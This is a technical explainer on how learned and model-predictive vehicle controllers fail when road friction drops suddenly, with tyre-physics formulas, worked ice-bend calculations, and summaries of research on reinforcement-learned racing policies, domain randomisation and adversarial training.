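# Learned vehicle controllers under sudden changes in road friction

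## Tyre grip and learned controllers

A car drives at a steady speed along a dry winter road and enters a long bend. Halfway round, meltwater has frozen overnight where trees shade the asphalt. When the car reaches the ice, its speed and steering angle are unchanged, but its tyres can get perhaps a fifth of the force from the road that they could before. If the bend needs more than that, the car slides wide or spins. The ice can be almost invisible. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola (2022) report in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces* that a layer 30 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hair, can reduce friction dramatically.

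A learned vehicle controller is software that steers, accelerates or brakes a car. Engineers build it at least partly by fitting it to data, rather than setting every rule and constant by hand. The data may come from real drives or from simulation. If they cover only dry roads, the fitting does not prepare the controller for a sudden patch of ice. Engineers call a change in friction within a few metres of road a friction jump, or "mu-jump", after the Greek letter μ, the symbol for the friction coefficient.

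### How a tyre makes force

The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can get from the road, divided by the load pressing the tyre down. With μ = 0.8, a tyre carrying 4,000 newtons can push with at most 3,200 newtons. As Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola's slides show, a car braking at the limit with all its wheels slows down at μ times 9.81 m/s², whatever its mass.

A rolling tyre produces force only if it slips a little against the road, and two quantities describe the slip:

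slip ratio: κ = (Rω − v) / v

slip angle: α = arctan(v_y / v_x)

In the slip ratio, R is the wheel's radius, ω its angular speed and v its forward speed. A freely rolling wheel has κ = 0 and a locked wheel has κ = −1. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, while *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) divides by the larger of Rω and v, which keeps the value between −1 and 1. The slip angle is the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels, where v_x and v_y are the speeds of the wheel's centre along and across the direction the tyre points. When the front wheels turn, they point in a new direction while the car still travels in the old one. The resulting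 slip angle produces the sideways force that turns the car.

As slip grows from zero, the force rises steeply, flattens, reaches a peak and then falls. ISO (2002), the international standards body, places the peak normally below 20% slip and below a slip angle of 20°. A common equation for the curve is the Magic Formula, which *An Exploration-Exploitation Approach to Anti-lock Brake Systems* (2023) uses in this form:

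μ(κ) = D sin[C arctan(Bκ − E(Bκ − arctan Bκ))]

The force is μ(κ) times the load. D sets the height of the curve's peak, and B, C and E set its steepness and shape. μ alone means the peak value. Under braking, once a wheel is past the peak, more slip reduces the force from the road. The brake then slows the wheel further, the slip grows again, and the wheel soon locks.

Braking and cornering draw on the same grip. If F_x is the force along the tyre, F_y the force across it and F_z the load, then

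√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z

and a drawing of this limit is a circle with radius μF_z, the friction circle. A real tyre's limit is closer to an ellipse. *AMZ Driverless* (2019), on an autonomous racing car, treats the ellipse as a budget of force and writes it into the controller as a constraint. Suppose a driver brakes with a force of 0.12 times the load. On dry road with μ = 0.9 this leaves 0.89 times the load for cornering, so the braking costs next to nothing. On ice with μ = 0.15 it leaves 0.09.

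The value of μ varies with the tyre, the temperature and the condition of the surface. The figures in the table below come from *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a page on a private website. The sliding value is μ when the tyre is well past the peak.

| Road surface | Peak μ | Sliding μ |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt or concrete | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.50–0.70 | 0.45–0.60 |
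| Hard-packed snow | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ice | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A private website is weak authority, but other sources give similar figures. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola give 0.80 ± 0.10 for dry road and 0.20 or less for thick hard ice. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on computer-generated driving video, cites 0.8 to 1.0 for dry bare road and 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow. Small differences in μ matter on ice because braking distance is inversely proportional to μ, so a car needs twice the distance at 0.10 that it needs at 0.20. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, winter values are so low because grip is limited by the shear strength of the snow or ice, which gives way under the tyre.

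### What the whole car does

A car understeers when it turns more slowly than expected for its speed and steering angle, typically because the front tyres have reached their grip limit. It oversteers when it turns faster than expected, typically because the rear tyres are sliding outwards. *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), a rule of the US road safety agency NHTSA, defines both by the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The sideslip angle is the angle between where the car points and where it travels.

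Ordinary cars already have two systems for these situations, and neither needs machine learning. Anti-lock brakes detect when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second. This keeps the slip near the peak of the force curve and leaves the tyre some sideways force for steering.

Electronic stability control helps keep a car heading where the driver steers. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), a computer works out the driver's intended heading from speed and steering angle, and compares it with the measured yaw rate and sideways acceleration. If they don't match, it brakes a single wheel to turn the car back towards the intended heading. It can also cut engine power. NHTSA estimated that the system would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and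 59% for sport utility vehicles. But the agency also said that stability control "cannot increase the available traction", and that a car going too fast for the road will still drift off it, though without spinning. The system responds to slip or rotation that has already begun, so the driver, or the software replacing the driver, has to choose a lower speed before the bend.

### Where learning enters

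In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that learn a model of how a system moves from methods that learn a policy directly. For a car, a policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements straight to steering, throttle and brake commands. It may be trained by imitating human drivers or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A learned vehicle model predicts the car's next state from its present state and a proposed command. It issues no commands itself, so another program must determine how to use the prediction.

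That program is usually model predictive control, or MPC. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Sensors supply the current state: position in the lane, speed, yaw rate and, usually by estimation, the sideslip angle.
2. An optimiser proposes a sequence of commands for the next seconds, and the vehicle model predicts the path that would result.
3. The optimiser scores the path. Distance from the lane centre, lost time and jerky steering all count against it, and the optimiser rules out any path that leaves the road or needs forces outside the friction circle.
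4. It adjusts the commands and repeats the prediction and the scoring until it finds no further improvement or runs out of time.
5. The car carries out the first command only, and the cycle starts again from fresh measurements.

The planner of Zhou and colleagues repeats its optimisation 50 times a second, so a car at 20 m/s moves 40 centimetres between plans. Frequent replanning corrects many small errors because each cycle starts from the car's actual position, but it doesn't correct a wrong value of the friction coefficient μ. Both the predicted tyre forces and the friction-circle limit depend on μ. If the model wrongly assumes a dry road, the optimiser finds a path that appears feasible but that the car can't follow, and the next plan starts from a worse position with the same wrong μ.

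Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Laurense and colleagues in which a conventional path-tracking controller, driving at the limit of grip, needed a friction coefficient accurate to within about 2%. Most driving is far from that limit and tolerates much larger errors, but on ice an ordinary bend can be at the limit. Zhou and colleagues add that, inside MPC, both a physical tyre model with constants from earlier measurements and a neural network may lose accuracy when the tyre or road differs from those in the data.

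Learned policies and MPC can overlap. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) trains a neural policy in advance to reproduce the solution of an optimal control problem, so the controller need not solve it while running. The difference still matters on ice, because an MPC with a physical tyre model has a value for μ that another program can change during the drive. A policy trained on dry road has the assumption of good grip spread over all its weights, so changing a single number cannot correct it. The same is true of a neural vehicle model, unless its designers gave it friction as an input or a way to adapt.

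### Familiar inputs, different consequences

A controller's training distribution is the range and sequence of situations in the data it learned from. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones it meets in use. The definition includes sequence because a data set may hold a thousand drives on dry asphalt and a thousand on ice, covering every value of μ that matters, without a single drive in which μ changes. A controller trained on that data might pass a changed-friction test, in which the whole run takes place at one friction different from that of training, and still fail on a friction jump. On a road that is icy throughout, it at least has the chance to build up speed with the grip it actually has.

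Research on self-driving cars has often studied changes that a camera can detect. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on the same expert drives and measured how far their ratings of a proposed path diverged. The ratings tend to agree in familiar scenes, so strong disagreement is a sign that the scene is new. The planner can then choose the path whose lowest rating is highest. This is a sensible way to detect a strange-looking junction, but it would probably miss a thin film of ice, because until the car starts to slide, the networks receive the inputs of an ordinary dry road and their ratings agree.

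Friction is in this sense a hidden variable. Write x for the measured state of the car, u for the command and f for the physics, and the next state is

x_next = f(x, u, μ)

The controller receives the vehicle state x and selects a control action u. The friction coefficient μ affects the result but isn't one of the controller's inputs. Oeltjen and colleagues note that standard onboard sensors cannot measure μ directly, and that the special sensors that can are expensive and hard to integrate. Cameras, lasers and microphones can classify the surface, but typically give only a coarse value for μ. Researchers also have trouble getting a true value to check their estimates against. On a test track, they can brake hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system and calculate μ from the deceleration, but *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values for Validation* (2024) points out that bends and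 other traffic mostly rule this out on real roads.

The tyre's own response gives little away in gentle driving, and the reason lies in the force curve. Zhou and colleagues use what engineers call the brush model, which for a wheel in straight-line motion and short of its limit reduces to

F = Cκ − C²κ|κ| / (3μF_z) + C³κ³ / (27μ²F_z²)

where C is the stiffness of the tyre. The first term does not contain μ, and at small slip it accounts for nearly all of the force. Suppose the wheel has to supply a twentieth of its load, and C is fifteen times the load. The formula then gives a slip of 0.34% on dry road with μ = 0.9 and 0.38% on ice with μ = 0.15, a difference of four parts in ten thousand in wheel speed. At a force of 0.14 times the load, the slip on ice is already about 80% larger than on dry road. Above 0.15 times the load, no amount of slip on ice is enough. So the clear evidence arrives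 just before the grip runs out.

This calculation assumes that C is the same on both surfaces. Some friction estimators instead rely on slight differences in C and infer the peak from the slope at low slip. But the methods compared in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) all need high slip, so the simulated test drive was deliberately aggressive. According to the paper, results are likely to be worse in natural driving. A policy that receives only current measurements must give the same command on asphalt and ice while those measurements are the same. If it also receives the commands and responses from the last second or so, it can in principle tell the surfaces apart, provided the tyres have worked hard enough during that time for the responses to differ.

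## A worked example: a car meets ice in a bend

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) round a bend with a radius of 80 m. The friction coefficient μ is 0.9 on the dry asphalt and drops to 0.2 where the ice begins, which is a mild value, since ice can be half as grippy as that. To stay on its line, the car has to accelerate towards the centre of the bend at

v²/R = 20²/80 = 5.0 m/s²

The dry road allows a lateral acceleration of up to μg = 0.9 × 9.81 = 8.8 m/s², so the car is using 57% of its grip. On the ice, μg is 1.96 m/s², which is 3.04 m/s² less than the car needs to follow the bend.

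### Running wide

After t seconds on the ice, the car is about ½ × 3.04 × t² metres outside its line. That comes to 0.4 m after half a second and 1.5 m after one second.

The car crosses a 10 m patch of ice in half a second and leaves it drifting outwards at 1.5 m/s. Even with all the dry grip back at once, it needs another 0.4 s to stop drifting, and by then it is 0.7 m wide of its line. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it just stays in. The error grows roughly with the square of the patch's length, so a 20 m patch leaves the car about 2.7 m wide of its line, in the next lane or off the road.

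These figures are for a point mass moving at constant speed, with all the available grip going into cornering from the first instant. A real car will usually do worse, because it has to rotate as well as change direction and its tyres give full force only at the right slip angle.

*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) reports a test of this situation with a real car at much lower speed. An automated Volkswagen GTI turned left at 5 m/s onto polished ice with μ = 0.10, while its controller assumed snow with μ = 0.25. At that speed, the tightest bend a car can follow has a radius of about 10 m on snow and about 25 m on ice. The car followed the centre line up to the ice, slid out through the edge of the course and recovered only when it reached snow on the far side.

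### Braking, and grip on one side only

A car's stopping distance is v²/(2μg). From 20 m/s, this is 23 m on the dry road and 102 m on the ice. If a controller fitted to dry roads starts braking 23 m before a stationary queue and the whole stretch is icy, the car is still travelling at 17.6 m/s when it reaches the queue.

Ice often covers only half the lane, for example where a wall shades one edge. Engineers call this split friction, and it adds a rotation. Take an 1,800 kg car with its weight shared equally between left and right, braking at the limit on both sides, with μ = 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Each side carries 8,829 N, so the left wheels pull back with 7,946 N and the right wheels with 1,766 N. The wheels run 0.8 m from the car's centre line, which gives a turning moment of

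(7,946 − 1,766) × 0.8 ≈ 4,900 N·m

towards the dry side. If the car's moment of inertia about its vertical axis is 3,000 kg·m², then after half a second with no correction it has swung by 12° and is rotating at 47° per second. Steering the other way could hold it straight, but tyres that are braking at the limit have no sideways force left. The controller has to give up some braking on the dry side to keep the car pointing down the road.

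### A learned controller on the ice

A controller fitted to dry roads is now driving the car through the bend. Until the front wheels touch the ice, every measurement matches an ordinary dry bend. We assume that the tyres' sideways stiffness is fifteen times their load per radian, the same ratio as in the earlier slip calculation. The brush model then gives a slip angle of 2.5° for the force the car needs on dry asphalt. On ice with μ = 0.2, the same tyre reaches its limit at 2.3°, so the front tyres are at their limit from the first metre of ice, before the controller has changed anything.

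The controller keeps predicting the dry-road force. After a tenth of a second the car is only 1.5 cm off its line, which looks like any small disturbance. The yaw rate is more informative, because the bend requires 14° per second and the ice can sustain less than 6. However, a vehicle model fitted at low slip can be wrong by that much even without ice. In *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (Song, 2026), a linear model of a car cornering at 25 m/s predicted a yaw rate of 31° per second, while a detailed simulator gave about 14.

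In data from dry roads, a car that is wide of its line and turning too slowly comes back when the steering angle increases, so a policy trained on such data steers more. Model predictive control also steers more, because each new plan starts further out and needs a tighter turn to get back. But the tyres are already at their limit, and beyond the peak of the tyre curve more steering reduces the cornering force. If that force drops by 30%, which is typical of a tyre sliding on ice, the car in the example is 1.8 m wide of its line after one second instead of 1.5 m.

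The best demonstration with a real vehicle is in *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control at The Limits of Handling* (Svensson, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2020), which tested a full-size Volvo FH16 truck. The truck drove towards a turn at 8 m/s, and μ fell from 0.8 to 0.2 on the approach. One version of the planner kept assuming 0.8. Its first plan followed the lane centre but required tyre forces that the road could not supply. The truck understeered as soon as it entered the corner, and each new plan moved further towards the outside. When the truck crossed into the opposing lane at 7 m/s, the planner disengaged and the truck braked fully, stopping 15 m outside its lane. The planner used a physical vehicle model, but a learned model with dry-road grip built into its weights would make the same kind of error.

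In a second test with the same truck, an obstacle representing a pedestrian appeared 20 m ahead on the slippery surface. The researchers compared the planner that assumed μ = 0.8 with one given the true value. For the first two seconds, the truck moved sideways almost identically under both, so the extra steering in the more aggressive μ = 0.8 plan did not help it avoid the obstacle. That plan caused high slip angles, and the truck no longer responded when it had to steer back, stopping 7 m outside the lane.

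Simulations show the same failure if they model the tyres well enough. In Song's low-friction test, a controller that assumed μ = 1 let the sideslip angle grow to about 99°, so the car was travelling sideways. A simpler vehicle model gave a sideslip angle of about 2° for the same manoeuvre because it underestimated how far the tyres saturate, so testing only on that model would have missed the failure.

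A controller that estimates friction as it drives can escape this loop, but it needs time. In *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Vaskov, Quirynen and colleagues (2023) simulated nine double lane changes in a row, the middle three on snow. Their controller with fixed asphalt values lost control after the change to snow in every main simulation. The version with an estimator converged on the new tyre curve within about a second, and its estimate of its own uncertainty reacted even sooner. In the example bend, the car travels 20 m on ice and drifts 1.5 m in one second.

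### When grip returns

Leaving the ice can be as dangerous as entering it. The controller has been adding steering that had no effect, so the front wheels are still turned sharply when they roll back onto dry asphalt.

Suppose the 1,800 kg car has a wheelbase of 2.7 m and its weight is split equally between front and rear. At 20 m/s, the front wheels reach the dry road 0.135 s before the rear wheels. If the steering angle is large enough for the front tyres to use all the dry grip, they push inwards with 7,946 N, while the rear tyres, still on ice, can provide at most 1,766 N. The difference acts 1.35 m from the centre of the car and produces a moment of about 8,300 N·m, well above that of the split-friction case. With the same moment of inertia as before, the yaw rate rises from about 6° to 27° per second before the rear wheels leave the ice, while the bend needs only 14° per second. The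 car had been sliding off the outside of the bend but now turns sharply towards the inside, and it will spin unless the rear tyres stop the rotation. Real tyres take a short distance to build up force, so the jolt is somewhat softer than this.

Driving guides teach people not to steer more when the car runs wide. For a front-wheel skid, *Recovering from a Skid*, from the Missouri Department of Transportation, advises drivers not to try to steer immediately, but to wait for traction to return and then steer where they want to go. *How to safely steer out of a skid*, from the Canadian Automobile Association, tells them to straighten the front wheels first. A controller trained only on dry roads has no data from which to learn to steer less in this situation.

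The car in Alsterda and colleagues' example slid from ice onto snow, which raised μ only from 0.10 to 0.25. Sliding onto dry asphalt would have raised it far more.

### A new friction value, or a familiar one at the wrong moment

The ice in the example could be unfamiliar to a learned controller in two ways. The controller may never have trained at μ = 0.2, or it may have trained at 0.2 many times but only in runs that were icy from start to finish. A changed-friction test checks for the first problem, but checking for the second requires a friction jump during a run.

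A policy can train extensively on both dry and icy roads and still have little experience of the state that a sudden loss of grip creates. Suppose it has driven this bend thousands of times at μ = 0.9 and thousands of times at μ = 0.2. It has learned that 20 m/s is fine on the dry road, but that on ice it must arrive at 12.5 m/s or less to avoid sliding off. Once it drives well, it hardly ever meets ice at 20 m/s in the middle of the bend, which is where the sudden drop in friction puts it. It may have made such mistakes early in training, but most of those runs ended in a crash, and they contain few examples of a good recovery.

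A policy with memory can still react too slowly. If friction never changes within a training run, old measurements stay valid throughout, so training does not teach a policy that infers the surface from recent measurements to discard them. Suppose its internal estimate amounts to an average over the last five seconds. Half a second after the jump, the car has already crossed the 10 m patch, but nine tenths of the average still come from dry road and the estimate is 0.83.

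So a test should specify the timing and order of surfaces as well as their friction values. Sweatman (1974), in *Preliminary investigation of the effects of a road friction change*, already treated the disturbance from a change of friction along a curve as a possible cause of lost control in its own right. In *LLA-MPC* (2025), a paper on autonomous racing, two adaptive controllers met a sudden 40% drop in friction. One adjusted quickly. The other, APACRace, responded very slowly, and it failed altogether when the researchers repeated the run with the same drop at an earlier point.

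A proper test also has to withhold the friction value from the controller until the car reaches the new surface. The simulated highway in *Policy Library CBF* (2026) has a black-ice patch with μ = 0.25 on a road that otherwise has μ = 1.0, and the controller's friction estimate updates only once the car is on the patch. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* simulates a lap in which the car starts on 23 m of dry road and then crosses five sections with μ = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, so a controller that keeps its first friction estimate will be wrong for most of the lap.

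### What no controller can do

Even a perfect controller, with the exact value of μ from the first centimetre of ice, has only 1.96 m/s² of acceleration to divide between turning and braking. Using all of it to turn takes the car round a circle of 204 m radius instead of 80 m. Braking lowers the speed, which makes the bend easier later, but leaves less force for turning now.

Klomp, Lidberg and Gordon (2014), in *On Optimal Recovery from Terminal Understeer*, worked out the best possible compromise for a point mass. First they define the highest speed at which the car can hold the bend:

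v_lim = √(μgR)

If the car enters at a higher speed v₀, the smallest possible maximum error comes from using all the grip, all the time, in one fixed direction over the ground. The path is then a parabola, like that of a thrown ball. The direction is tilted backwards from the centre of the bend by an angle θ, where

cos θ = v_lim² / v₀²

The more the car's speed exceeds v_lim, the closer this direction is to pure braking. The car is at its widest after a time v₀ sin θ/(μg), when it has slowed to v_lim²/v₀. For a speed of 20 m/s, a 60 m radius and μ = 0.4, the best possible path runs 8.6 m wide. A separate optimisation with a full vehicle model gave 8.9 m, so the point-mass model estimates the limit well.

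In the example bend, v_lim is 12.5 m/s and θ is 67°. If the ice never ends, even the best possible controller runs about 38 m wide. The car reaches its widest point after 9.4 s, when its speed is 7.8 m/s. More training data cannot reduce the 38 m, which depends only on speed, radius and grip.

According to the formula, a car that uses all its grip to turn stays closer to its lane for about the first three seconds than one that follows the parabola. After half a second it has run 0.4 m wide, rather than 0.5 m. Turning is therefore better on a short patch of ice and braking on a long one, but the length of the patch is usually unknown when the car first meets the ice. Ordinary stability control doesn't solve this problem. It brakes single wheels to rotate the car, but Klomp and colleagues point out that rotating a car at the limit of grip does not guarantee a tighter path. In their simulations,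 braking along the parabola did significantly better.

Alsterda and colleagues likewise concluded from their test that once the car was on ice, no manoeuvre could have ensured safety, so the controller would have had to act earlier.

The car can slow down more easily before it reaches the ice. Braking fully on dry, straight road, it needs about 14 m and less than a second to slow from 20 m/s to the safe 12.5 m/s. At a gentler 3 m/s², it needs about 40 m. On the ice, the same reduction takes 62 m and leaves no grip for cornering. When Svensson and colleagues gave their planner the true friction ahead of time, the truck slowed from 8 to 5.5 m/s before the corner and stayed in its lane. They had measured the track beforehand and stored the values in a map, so the result shows the benefit of knowing the friction in advance but not how a car would get that information. On snow, the controller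 in *VLM-CASE* (2026) also avoided cornering failures by slowing before each curve.

Assuming ice everywhere, instead of using information about the friction, can also cause collisions. Svensson and colleagues drove the truck at 15 m/s on a surface with μ = 0.8 while its planner assumed a cautious 0.4, and made the obstacle appear 15 m ahead. The planner found no collision-free path within its force limits, and the truck hit the obstacle at 13.9 m/s with its front tyres using less than half of their grip. When the planner used the correct friction value, the truck steered past the obstacle.

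## Reinforcement-learned drivers on less grip than they trained on

Svensson and colleagues could correct their truck's planner by giving it a different value for the friction coefficient μ. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such value to correct. In 2020, researchers at Sony and the University of Zurich presented such a policy for Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation racing game with realistic car physics. It lapped faster than the best of more than 50,000 human players. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) also changed the tyres' grip and report the results in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

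### The Gran Turismo driver

The policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It received the car's velocity and acceleration, its angle to the centre line of the track, 13 distances to the track's edge, and the curvature of the track at ten points between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds ahead. It also received its previous steering command and a signal for contact with a wall, but not friction. It output a steering angle and a single value for throttle or brake.

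The reward at each step was

r = (progress along the centre line) − c·v²

where v is the car's speed, c is a constant, and the second term applies only while the car touches a wall. Without this penalty, the cars didn't brake for sharp curves and simply ground along the walls. When the researchers tried a fixed penalty, the policy either ignored it or stood still to avoid any risk of contact. A penalty that grows with the car's kinetic energy solved both problems.

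Training used four consoles, each simulating 20 cars in real time. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two kinds of network side by side. A critic network learns from stored driving data to estimate the future reward of a command in a given situation. The policy network learns to favour commands with high estimates, but keeps some randomness so that it keeps trying alternatives. Beating the fastest human lap took 56 to 73 hours of training and, on average, about 946,000 km of simulated driving.

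The policy's best lap took 1:15.913, 0.15 s faster than the human record. Over ten laps in a row, its times had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, compared with 480 milliseconds for a human driver from the top 1%. An expert player said he could in principle drive the same line but would hit the wall 999 times out of 1,000. So the policy drove very close to the limit of grip, which it had learned with one car, one set of tyres and one track.

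Fuchs and colleagues then changed the tyre friction without retraining the policy. With more grip, the policy corrected its path in most places, but in two curves it steered as if the outward force were stronger than it was, touched the inner edge and lost a tenth of a second in total. With less grip, it still drove sensible lines through all but the three sharpest curves, where it took too aggressive a path and ran into the outer edge at the end of the curve. Similarly, in a different car with less grippy tyres, it drove well on straights and in slight curves but sometimes overshot the sharp ones.

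Fuchs and colleagues don't say how much they raised or lowered the friction, so the results show how the policy fails but not how large a change makes it fail. They also changed the friction before each run, not during it, so the policy never encountered a sudden change in grip.

### Why extra grip is forgiven and missing grip is not

The sharpest curves are the hardest because the car has to brake most before them. Suppose it approaches at speed v₁, and v₂ is the highest speed at which it can take the curve with the friction of training, μ₀. A fast policy learns to brake as late as possible, at a distance

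d = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2μ₀g)

before the curve. Now friction falls to rμ₀, where r is less than 1. Full braking over the same distance removes only a fraction r of the difference v₁² − v₂². The curve itself has also become slower, because the square of the highest possible speed is now only r·v₂². Subtracting this from the square of the speed at which the car actually arrives gives

v_entry² − r·v₂² = (1 − r)·v₁²

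The excess therefore depends on the approach speed. With 10% less grip and an approach at 50 m/s, a car reaches a tight curve with v₂ = 20 m/s at 24.7 m/s when it can hold only 19.0, so it needs 69% more sideways force than the tyres can provide. For a fast, shallow curve with v₂ = 45 m/s, it needs only 14% more. The policy in Gran Turismo chose new commands 60 times a second and could certainly detect that the car was still too fast, but a car already braking at the limit cannot brake harder.

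With 10% more grip, the car could take the tight curve at 21 m/s but still takes it at 20, which is about 5% slower. It also slows down earlier than expected, so the policy can ease off the brake. If the car turns in too sharply, the policy can steer less. Both corrections require less force than the tyres can supply, whereas the corrections on a slippery track require more than they can supply.

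A car on an ordinary road has spare grip that a racing car lacks. The example car in the earlier bend needed 5.0 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which any surface with μ above 0.51 can supply. A policy driving that car might pass a test at μ = 0.6 without having learned anything about slippery roads, and then let the car slide off the road at μ = 0.5.

### Two later tests

Koirala and Fleming (2024), in *F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested policies that had learned entirely from recordings, an approach called offline reinforcement learning that avoids the crashes of learning by trial and error. The study used only the simulator for F1TENTH, a racing platform for cars a tenth of full size. A simple controller that steered towards points on a known racing line supplied 100 recorded runs on one track.

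An ensemble of decision trees, which trained in about a minute on an ordinary processor, scored best in most tests. Koirala and Fleming then tested the agents on an unfamiliar track, lowering the sideways friction in steps from its default of 0.8. The decision trees lost more of their score than any other agent. Three agents based on generative models, the type of network that also produces text and images, lost the least.

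Koirala and Fleming don't explain the difference. Longer memory doesn't fully account for it, because only one of the three successful agents, a transformer, received the last 20 steps of driving. The other two received three steps, the same as the decision trees. The recordings also came from a single friction setting, so no agent had data from which to learn how the car handles on a slippery track. The test does show that the ranking of agents at the training friction can be a poor guide to their ranking on less grip.

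In *High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in simulation to drift a full-size electric car through tight turns, with its rear tyres sliding. They could not change the friction of the real test surface, which had a peak of about 0.8 to 0.9, so they varied the friction in the simulator instead. When the policy had trained at a friction of 0.55, the real car completed only 127 of the 180 degrees of a U-turn, on a surface with more grip than the simulated one.

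The controller in this test also used model predictive control (MPC) alongside the learned policy. Before each turn, the policy drove a matching curve in simulation, and the resulting path became the plan. On the real car, the policy supplied the main commands, and MPC added corrections to keep the car on that path.

| Friction in the simulator | U-turn | Right-angle turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.86 s | 3.26 s |
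| 0.85 | 4.81 s | 3.19 s |
| 0.75 | 5.16 s | 3.98 s |
| 0.65 | 7.24 s | 4.66 s |
| 0.55 | 127 of 180° completed | 53 of 90° completed |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.55 to insufficient force from the ground. That would make sense if the real road had less grip than the simulator, but it had more. A likelier explanation is that drifting requires the tyres to slide, and commands that make the rear tyres slide at μ = 0.55 may not do so at 0.85, so the car doesn't rotate as planned. If so, extra grip is harmless only when the manoeuvre stays below the tyres' limit, as in normal driving, whereas a drift deliberately exceeds it.

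The same study has better evidence of how a learned policy performs by itself on a real road. Without the MPC corrections, a policy trained in conditions as close as possible to the real ones completed the whole U-turn in simulation, but only 101 of 180 degrees on the real car, which then hit the edge of the course. On a road still wet from rain, it completed 47 degrees of a 90-degree turn. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the friction changed during the run as the sliding tyres heated up, but they give no friction measurements from the turn itself, and errors in the simulated car could also have contributed.

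### Training on many values of friction

If a policy fails because it trained at one friction, an obvious remedy is to train it at many. Engineers call this domain randomisation. In its usual form the algorithm is short:

1. Choose a range for μ, say 0.1 to 1.0, and decide how often each part of the range should occur.
2. Draw a value at random and give the simulated tyres that much grip.
3. Let the policy drive one run without access to the value, and store the measurements, commands and rewards.
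4. After a batch of runs, adjust the policy's weights to increase the average reward over all of them.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average no longer improves.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

E_μ [ Σ γᵗ r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at step t and E_μ is the average over the random values of μ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less.

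*High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Mei and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that drifted simulated cars round corners at 80 to 128 km/h in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each training run began with new tyre conditions, and the researchers report that the policy could then handle unfamiliar vehicles with different masses and tyre friction.

Because the program draws μ only once per run, the policy still never experiences a friction jump. A small change to step 2 fixes this. Instead of one value of μ, the program draws a series of road segments with random lengths and friction values, such as 60 m at 0.9, then 15 m at 0.2, then 100 m at 0.8. The policy then regularly reaches ice at a speed it chose for dry asphalt, so the training data include the missing slides and recoveries.

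Each section has to be long enough to affect how the car moves. Suppose the program draws a new μ between 0.2 and 0.9 60 times a second. Half a second of driving then contains 30 draws, and their average nearly always lies between 0.48 and 0.62. The car would behave roughly as it does on a road with uniform, mediocre grip, with some added vibration. A policy could do well in such training without ever experiencing half a second on ice.

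If the sections are long enough, a policy with memory also learns in training to give more weight to recent measurements, because relying on an old estimate of the grip leads to crashes. A policy without memory can't do this, so it has to use one speed on a bend that looks the same wet, dry or frozen.

### Training against an adversary

Random draws may seldom hit on the worst case. In adversarial training, a second network learns to cause trouble for the policy, and the policy learns to drive well in spite of it. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, applied this to keeping a car in its lane on a snowy road. Their aim was to find

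π* = arg max_π min_π̄ E [ Σ γᵗ r_t ]

where π is the driving policy and π̄ the adversary. At every step, both networks propose a steering and throttle command, and the simulated car executes a mixture of the two:

executed command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command

With α = 0.1, the adversary has a tenth of the influence. A critic network learns to predict the reward that follows from the mixed command. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase this prediction and the adversary's weights to reduce it.

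The researchers trained four controllers in CARLA, with artificial snowflakes in the camera image and some lane markings missing. The baseline was DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses critic networks. AR-DDPG adds the adversary, and AR-RDPG adds both the adversary and a memory of earlier measurements. In these three, separate image-processing networks first estimate the course of the lane. The fourth controller, AR-CADPG, also trained against an adversary but works directly from the camera image, with an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts. Each controller then drove 50 random routes. The table gives its typical distance from the lane centre (the root-mean-square error), that error as a share of lane width, and the standard deviation.

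| Controller | Error | Share of lane width | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.42 m | 12.0% | 0.22 m |
| AR-DDPG | 0.34 m | 9.7% | 0.17 m |
| AR-RDPG | 0.27 m | 7.7% | 0.14 m |
| AR-CADPG | 0.23 m | 6.6% | 0.11 m |

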